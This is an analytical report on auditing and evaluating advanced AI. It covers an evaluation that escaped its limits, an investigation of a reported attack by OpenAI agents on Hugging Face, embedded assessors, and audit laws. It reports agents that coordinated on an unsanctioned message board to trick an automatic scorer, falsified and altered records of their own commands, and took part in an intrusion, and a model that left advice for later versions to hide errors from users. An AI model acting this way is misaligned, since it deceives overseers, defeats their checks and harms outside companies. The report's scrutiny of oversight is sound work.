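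AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The evaluation had started on 25 July, but AISI's security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July, so some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. OpenAI learned of it on 3 August, six days after the alarm. An assessor scoring AISI's response could reasonably use any of these intervals, and would reach very different verdicts depending on which one they chose.

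These incidents add a cost to the earlier formula for harm avoided. If evaluators run m dangerous tests a year, each test has a chance q of reaching a real system, and the average harm when that happens is k, then

net benefit = harm avoided − m · q · k

If 500 tests were run each year and each had a 0.4 percent chance of reaching real systems (both figures are invented), two a year would do so on average. Doubling the number of tests without improving containment would raise that to four. The harm from the July incidents seems to have been small, so testing may still have been well worthwhile, but the chance of a test reaching real systems will probably rise as models become better at hacking.

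One mistake by a popular evaluator can add an incident to several developers' records at once, even though none of them made it. OpenAI says that Irregular reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same test environment.

An evaluator could avoid most such incidents by disconnecting its tests from the internet, but it might then underestimate what a model can do for a real attacker. If an institute were penalized for every escape but not for missed capabilities, it would have the same kind of incentive as the auditor who moved hours from testing to paperwork. OpenAI promised to review its process for approving internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, which seems better than banning them.

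A public audit office that reviewed an AI institute would need to weigh both sides of the formula. It could easily count the models tested and reports published, but these are procedural measures. It would learn more by paying someone to retest a random sample of the faults that developers claimed to have fixed after the institute's tests. By the rule of three, if 30 fixes all held, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The office could also check the institute's logs for tests that exceeded their limits, including any that the institute's monitoring had missed.

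### Six days at OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face also began in a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on its own models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators' report confirms the total.

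The investigators found that about 700 agents were responsible for the attack, while outsiders had believed it was one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

They also explained why the agents joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours they had found a general way to cheat, but they mistakenly thought the scorer might fail them if it detected this. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

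It's harder to say how much of this the public learned because of the investigation. OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and that report drew partly on the investigators' work. OpenAI might have disclosed the scale of the attack anyway, but it had less room to understate it because the investigators were about to publish their own figures.

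OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have less than seven minutes per record, with no time left for the messages on the board. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

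The agents doing the analysis mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One of these agents failed to make clear that the conduct it described was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that it had done so on purpose, but a blind spot shared with the model under investigation could cause the same failure. Reading selected conversations directly, as the researcher did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment, helps less if the reader relies on a summary to choose them.

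At least 96 of the records, more than 7 percent, were also unreliable because an agent had deliberately falsified what a command appeared to do. The true share may be higher, because Greenblatt says the fakes the investigators saw were all easy to notice, and a convincing fake would have looked like a genuine record. The agents also tried to alter records later, but the investigators saw no case in which they changed the underlying source of the transcripts.

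OpenAI agreed to let the investigators examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack. The terms excluded several obvious questions: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising its infrastructure after 13 July.

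The investigators also couldn't question the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what its agents had written but couldn't change one condition, such as removing the impossible tasks, and rerun the test to see whether the agents still cheated. The Decoder reports that METR had called for more than this, namely independent investigations of how agents' motives arise from their training and deployment, or at least independent review of such investigations.

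Other outsiders examined some of the excluded areas. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood, by contrast, took no payment and published their own conclusions. Those conclusions are good evidence about what the agents were trying to do in one week of July, but they don't show whether OpenAI has made a repeat less likely.

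### Whether earlier evaluations missed the danger

Apollo Research examined GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage before its release. In a summary dated 9 July, Apollo reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The day before, OpenAI's agents had set up the message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

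This was mostly a failure of coverage, since nobody had asked Apollo to assess the model mainly responsible. OpenAI describes that model as an internal-only research model comparable in scale to Sol. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, so even a perfect evaluation of Sol alone would have missed the source of the rest.

It's debatable whether Apollo missed even that twentieth. Its conclusion was about catastrophic scheming, whereas the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Sol could also have behaved this way without being any worse than its predecessors, in which case the conclusion was correct. But anyone reassured by that conclusion would probably have assumed that the model wouldn't help break into another company.

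Comparing each model with earlier ones can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Apollo found GPT-5.2 broadly comparable to other recent models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and later reported that GPT-5.4 was comparable to GPT-5.2. It then found no substantially elevated risk in GPT-5.5 relative to models that included GPT-5.4, and compared Sol with recent OpenAI models. If risk had risen by 20 percent at each of these four steps, it would have roughly doubled overall (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1) without any single comparison looking alarming. Apollo usually compares a model with several predecessors, which makes such a rise easier to spot, but a fixed standard would keep the baseline from shifting.

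Apollo also deserves some credit for earlier warnings. In November 2025 it reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, broke rules and denied what it had done. These are milder versions of the conduct in July, though Apollo judged that the model probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo has also reported that its own tests for the precursors of scheming were poor predictors of results on its tests for scheming itself.

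Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a conclusion. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) lists that model among several that speculated in their reasoning about whether they were being tested, and argues that this undermines the evidence from evaluations. A rating based on the number of completed assessments would penalize Apollo for declining, even if that was more accurate than giving a reassuring answer.

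Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. This is largely right, since agents had been using message boards in training for two months, and someone with access to the training records could have noticed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives another example from training, in which Sol began leaving advice for its future versions to hide errors from users.

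Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. Its claim is also a little too strong. Better access would have helped, but Sol took part in the attack, so a test that gave many copies of it impossible tasks and a way to communicate might also have produced something similar. Apollo had also compared Sol with pre-release versions, so it already had access to slightly more than the final model.

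### Embedded assessors and "employee-like" access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had already promised to do. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to the company's commitments under the White House Accord.

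| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models; no publishing on internal-only ones |
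| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Assessors at OpenAI will get deeper access than outsiders usually do. OpenAI told ITPro that they will receive some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, compared with at most 18 person-days on site for the Hugging Face investigators.

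Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

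Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

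OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

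This defends the terms as a first step, but they still fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, largely agrees. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors and finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the Accord, but thinks it has not met the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but outsiders should count it as help for OpenAI until Goodfire publishes findings they can use to check the company.

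Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He knows unusually well how such investigations work, but he also has a reason to be critical because OpenAI dismissed him. The sequence of events doesn't show why it did so. Whatever the reason, assessors who depend on approved contacts may learn less if employees think helping them is risky.

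Apollo has since complained as well. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo's announcement had listed four areas, including internal use of the models. If the account is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer its original questions.

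### What a clean report can mean

Several of these reports will presumably appear in 2027, and some may describe no serious faults. How reassuring that would be depends on the assessor's chance of finding a fault and being able to publish it. Let p be the chance of a serious fault before the assessment, and d the chance that the public report would reveal it if it existed. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a fault exists despite a clean report is

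p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20 percent and the assessor finds 80 percent of the faults in what it examines. These figures are invented, but the restrictions resemble those in the OpenAI agreements.

| Restriction | d | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% |
| Assessor sees half the places where a fault could be | 40% | 13% |
| It also can't publish half of what it finds | 20% | 17% |
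| Developer steers it away from the fault | 0% | 20% |

With the first two restrictions combined, a clean report barely changes the original estimate, even though the assessor is just as skilled. In the last row, readers learn nothing from a clean report, but they might still feel reassured if they don't know how the developer chose what the assessor would see.

The restriction on publishing matters particularly for Transluce, which will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. An internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, its public report could still show no problems. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will have much better evidence than the public.

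Limits on talking to staff also lower d. Suppose 3 of 300 employees know about a fault and the assessors can talk to 15. If those 15 are in effect a random sample, the chance that they include anyone who knows is only about 14 percent. OpenAI could make that chance much higher by choosing the people closest to the work, or lower by leaving them out. If staff could approach the assessors privately, the assessors would hear about the fault if any one of the three decided to tell them.

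OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of the restrictions. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, and publishing a description of a weak safeguard could help someone defeat it. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to. But it could also use this power to turn away a harsh critic, so it would help if assessors disclosed how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

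Apollo's terms are meant to prevent the worst abuses. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the findings, but it also lets OpenAI block the publication of testimony that nobody else can verify. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

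That right is an improvement on the summer's monitoring pilot. METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but published only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed a trivial detail or a major finding.

Transluce has gone further and promised to list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would supply much of the information missing from most older evaluation reports. Readers can treat a clean report as fairly good evidence about the tests and released models that Transluce examined if OpenAI declines only one minor request out of twenty. But if OpenAI declines every request for the records of a particular training run, readers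 should assume the report provides no evidence about that run.

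## What audit laws and company commitments require

OpenAI and its embedded assessors settled by contract what the assessors could see and publish. Several legislatures now set such terms by law. The conclusions the law requires from auditors, and the records that remain afterward, largely determine whether anyone can later tell if the audits worked. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company posted a document will rarely be wrong, so checking that conclusion reveals very little about the auditor.

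### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that helps employers choose job applicants, for example by sorting CVs or scoring video interviews. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined how the law worked.

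The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool passes 40 of 200 men (20 percent) and 24 of 200 women (12 percent). The impact ratio for women is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. By convention, American regulators give extra scrutiny to ratios below 0.8. But Local Law 144 doesn't require the auditor to conclude that the tool is unfair, and the employer can post the ratio and keep using the tool unchanged, because compliance doesn't depend on how high the ratio is.

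The ratio has an advantage over most conclusions in AI auditing, because a second auditor with the same data should get the same number. Groves counts this standard test among the law's few successes. If enough employers had posted their ratios, a city official could therefore have compared them from year to year to see whether hiring tools became less biased.

Very few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Groves, who worked with some of the same researchers, puts the number of employers with published audits at around 20.

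The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting those figures. The law covers a tool only if it replaces an employer's judgment or "substantially assists" it, which roughly means that the tool's output is the main reason for a decision. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. The 18 employers that posted audits would represent full compliance if they were the only ones of the 391 using a covered tool, but only 9 percent compliance if 200 were. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or uses no covered tool.

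The audits that employers did post are also a poor sample. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 16 employers with good results and only 2 with bad results post their audits, 11 percent of the posted audits will show a problem, although half of the tools have one. If those 2 employers then took their reports down, the posted figure would fall to zero even though no tool had changed.

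Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. She blames its narrow scope, weak enforcement, auditors' difficulty getting data, and the lack of any duty to act on audit results. One of her interviewees said lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also finds that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

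The evidence that few employers posted audits is strong, but it doesn't directly show what happened to hiring. Auditors told Groves that the law had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards for their use of AI. Other employers may have dropped a biased tool before an auditor could measure its bias. To estimate such effects, the city would have needed impact ratios from before the law, including ratios from employers that never posted an audit.

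In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that tested the law's enforcement much more directly. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department had found about 6 percent of them.

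The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's complaint system by calling its 311 helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations and had received only two. If the test calls were typical and everyone complained by phone, about eight people may have tried to complain. Even that number is small, probably in part because job applicants usually can't tell whether a tool rejected them or whether the employer had to have it audited.

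The Comptroller could check the department's work this way because employers must post their audits on public websites. If the law had employers send their audits privately to the city instead, the department would have been much harder to check. The review is strong evidence about the department's enforcement, but it doesn't show whether the auditors calculated the ratios correctly.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

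The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each of the platform's obligations, which include handling illegal content and assessing the risks the platform creates for society. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor then combines them into an overall opinion.

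If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform has a month to report what it will do about them, and must justify any recommendation it rejects. It later publishes the audit report and its response. Researchers can trace a finding from the audit to the platform's response, then check whether it recurs in the next year's audit. Few other audit regimes make public so much of what happens between a finding and a change in conduct.

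Under the Act, the European Commission also investigates some of the audited platforms itself, so auditors' conclusions can be checked against its findings. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches. It found that the paid blue checkmark misled users about who had been verified, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

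A researcher scoring X's auditors against this decision would have to use the auditors' conclusions on those three obligations. The overall opinion would be of little use, because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. An auditor could miss all three breaches, criticise X for something else and still give a negative overall opinion that matched the Commission's decision.

Even if the auditors' conclusions matched the Commission's on all three breaches, this would be weak evidence of skill, because the auditors knew where to look and roughly what the Commission thought. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings on the same three breaches in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. A missed breach would therefore be much stronger evidence against the auditors than a match would be in their favour. Three matches would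 also be too few to estimate a detection rate.

A fairer comparison would use breaches that the Commission first alleged after an auditor had reported. The Commission would also need to examine some obligations chosen at random. If it investigates only where it suspects a breach, it may never examine the obligations that an auditor marked negative, and researchers would learn little about whether the auditor was too harsh.

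### What AI companies have promised

AI developers committed to outside review before any law required it, but their promises were modest. Anthropic's earlier safety framework provided for an outside review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If the framework required a test for dangerous capabilities before each release, the reviewer would check whether Anthropic had run the test, but not whether the test was any good.

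By June 2026, Anthropic wanted the law to require much more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a proposal to give an independent evaluator access to a developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review of how rigorous the report was and whether the redactions were appropriate, and would have to say whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the level of risk.

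A later test can show that an evaluator was wrong to accept a developer's claim about risk, so the proposal would leave a record of judgments that someone could score. The earlier review would mostly record whether a company ran the tests it promised, and such a report can be accurate even if the tests are useless. However, the proposal was advice to legislators and did not bind Anthropic or anyone else.

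Most developers had promised even less than Anthropic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning their frameworks gave no role to an internal team that checks whether staff follow the rules.

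Companies seem able to score higher than they do. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, the part that includes audit, where the median was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve governance fairly easily because other industries have already developed ways to do it, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

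These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A developer with an excellent internal audit team would score zero if its framework never mentioned the team, and a developer that ignored its team's advice could score well if its framework described the team in detail. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that some of the scoring is subjective. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so another group could score the same frameworks and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree.

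Their findings on wording matter more for outside auditors. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor deciding whether a company "considered" a pause will almost always find that it did. Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors.

### The audit rules of 2026

In 2026 governments and companies adopted several new rules on auditing advanced AI. The table also includes New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which date from 2025 and cover many of the same developers.

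| Rule | Audited party | Auditor | Criteria | Published output | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Independent third party hired by the developer | The law's safety duties, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report | No licence or inspection |
| California AB 1405 | Organisations that choose an audit | Registered auditor | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditor's details; the report goes to the client | State agency can investigate and deregister |
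| California SB 813 | Organisations that choose an IVO | Auditor with a state credential (IVO) | Methods the IVO proposes in its application | Criteria for IVOs; each IVO reports yearly to the agency and legislature | State agency can suspend or withdraw the credential |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | No yearly auditor | Developer's own framework | Framework | None |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general models | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Severe risks from the model | Summaries where necessary | EU AI Office can test models itself |
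| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Outside auditor or evaluator chosen by the company | Whether controls work as intended | Nothing required | Company's board committee receives the reports |

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, with much the same definitions and thresholds. The main addition is a yearly audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls a step from disclosure to independent verification. The audit applies to companies that exceed the computing threshold in California's law and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year.

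The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must include the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

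An Illinois auditor who found the missing filter from the earlier example would have to report it if it counted as a material deviation. If the company's promise were vaguer, the auditor might have nothing to report.

The audit could cover slightly more than the framework. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would presumably have to consider whether the developer's claims about its models are true. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could find that a developer had wrongly called its model safe and still conclude that it had complied, because it had relied on a weak test reasonably and in good faith.

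The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions. Other parts of the law keep unredacted reports and auditors' working papers out of public records if officials obtain them, so the drafters evidently expected this to happen sometimes.

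To protect confidential information, a developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may limit note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These precautions against theft are understandable, but they would make the audit hard to repeat. A second auditor trying to learn which configuration records the first had read might have only the published description of the "nature of the information reviewed". Section 10 requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but has no similar rule for the auditor's working papers.

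Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't test whether they are. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that there is no licence, registry or disciplinary board to back up these conditions. They run an AI assurance company and would probably benefit from a formal profession, but the text of the law supports their point.

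The Malackowskis also claim that the law rules out AI evaluators with research ties to the developers they would audit. That seems too strong, because the law forbids a financial interest, and a research partnership doesn't always create one. The distinction matters because Illinois would have few suitable auditors left if it excluded everyone who had worked with a developer. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but have less experience testing models, while the evaluators have the opposite problem.

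Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the company may worry more about bad publicity from an audit than about the fine.

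California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans unregistered auditors from 2029. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, then brought some deadlines forward with Executive Order N-9-26. Mondaq (2026) reports that the state must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. It gives two different deadlines for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

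An auditor under AB 1405 assesses the controls that an organisation needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, the auditor's report must include results, supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies and the limits of the audit. The auditor must also report whether the organisation followed its own safety standards. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the auditor gives this report to the audited organisation. The summary mentions no duty to publish it.

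An organisation can therefore commission an audit and show the report only if it likes the result. Suppose 100 organisations commission audits and half of them have a serious fault. An auditor who detects 60 percent of the faults will produce 70 clean reports, 20 of them wrong. One who detects 20 percent will produce 90 clean reports, 40 of them wrong. If organisations publish only the clean reports, the worse auditor will appear to have more safe clients.

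SB 813 gives organisations another reason to want an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Mondaq reads this as a possible mitigating factor for the defendant. The provision doesn't mention what the auditor concluded, so on its face it rewards undergoing an audit regardless of the result. A judge might still want to see the report, and the lawsuit would then allow a comparison between the auditor's conclusion and a harm that actually happened. Such comparisons would be informative, but they would cover only audits followed by harm.

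Earlier drafts of SB 813 focused much more on results. One version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had private bodies certify AI models under plans to keep risk at an acceptable level. In a lawsuit, courts would have initially presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The certifiers would have reported each year on how well existing safeguards dealt with risks, including those already observed.

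The draft that the Assembly committee examined in July 2026 had dropped that presumption but still addressed results. An AI system could meet its "advanced safety standard" only by achieving "demonstrable outcomes" for safety and reliability. A state commission would have written the standard and could have run voluntary pilots to test whether its standards worked. The final law contains none of this. The state will instead select IVOs by criteria such as their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts, and each IVO will propose its own metrics and methods.

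Losing the pilots probably did the most harm to later evaluation. In 2024, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which standards for outside testing would be effective, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence. A pilot could have had two IVOs assess the same system or included planted faults. The state could still arrange a pilot with volunteers, but the law no longer mentions one.

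Each IVO must still send a yearly report to the state agency and the legislature. In it, the IVO must summarise its standards and methods and describe changes to its governance, its funding and the information in its application. It doesn't have to disclose how many audits it performed, how many faults it found or how many its clients repaired, so it could comply without revealing whether its methods had ever detected anything.

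The agency could still address ineffective audits through its rules for suspending IVOs. When it writes them, it must consider conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question. Repeated failure to find obvious faults would seem to qualify, but someone would have to measure it. AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, so a reviewer could re-examine an old audit after a fault was discovered. That requirement may conflict with Illinois's rules if a developer wants one audit to satisfy both states, because Illinois lets the developer forbid the auditor from keeping documents.

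Sources disagree on whether New York's RAISE Act requires any audit. Latham & Watkins find "no analog in California or New York law" to the Illinois audit, and the Malackowskis agree that New York requires no audit. But Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. If so, that single audit couldn't show whether the developer improved afterwards.

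**The EU's code of practice.** Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most powerful general models can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office. They also agree to let independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, so their conclusions come closer to measuring outcomes than an Illinois finding of substantial compliance does. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, so it could repeat an evaluator's tests. But the public gets only summaries, so outsiders would have to rely on the AI Office's account of how the results compared.

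On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a one-page agreement. The National Law Review describes its four layers: the company runs controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended, and an independent board committee makes sure problems get fixed. The agreement is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't specify auditors' qualifications or methods, or require companies to publish the results.

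How demanding the "working as intended" test is depends on how the auditor determines what was intended, and the Accord leaves that choice to the auditor and the company that pays it. An auditor could send a forbidden request to every copy of a model and count how many refuse, which would reveal the missing filter within minutes. But the managers in that example left the filter off on purpose, so the control would pass if the auditor relied on their account of what they intended. The company's written framework would be a better guide to its intentions.

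### Legal duties and minimum effort

People involved in writing these rules disagree about how much a legal duty improves an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind California's auditor bills, worries that companies will test their models for show, but she argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. He thinks assessors may then struggle to get support for deeper changes.

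Local Law 144 gives some support to both Bauer-Kahan and O'Shaughnessy. It imposed a legal duty, but a weak one, and most of the employers the students examined had posted nothing. The Digital Services Act has heavier penalties, and its audits take place every year. This suggests that enforcement affects whether audits happen, which is Bauer-Kahan's point. It doesn't answer O'Shaughnessy, because a platform can pay for a yearly audit and still do no more than its lawyers advise. A researcher could test his claim by comparing how well legally required and voluntary audits detect the same planted faults.

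### What an evaluator could learn from each rule

The White House Accord, as written, would yield nothing that an outsider could evaluate. New York's law will produce frameworks and incident reports, but at most one audit per developer. California will have registered auditors, ten years of files and complaints about misconduct. A state official with access to the files could run useful back-checks, but the published material will mainly show that auditors registered and described their methods. The EU's AI Office may hold better evidence on models than any American state, but most of it is not public.

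The Digital Services Act offers the most complete public data, although it covers online platforms. Researchers can use its reports to calculate what share of recommendations companies accept and how often the same fault returns. The Commission's own cases can show some of what auditors missed.

Illinois comes closest among the American laws. From 2028 it should produce yearly reports on named developers, with each auditor's methods and the material deviations it found. The simplest way to use these reports would be to count deviations over time, but a trend would take years to detect. Suppose auditors can check 30 commitments at each of six developers, or 180 commitments a year. With 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level, detecting a fall in broken commitments from 10 to 5 percent would take about 430 commitments in each period, or nearly two and a half years of audits before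 the change and as many after it. The real number would be higher, because commitments at the same company tend to fail together. Even if a fall were detected, it might be due to safer developers, weaker auditors or vaguer commitments.

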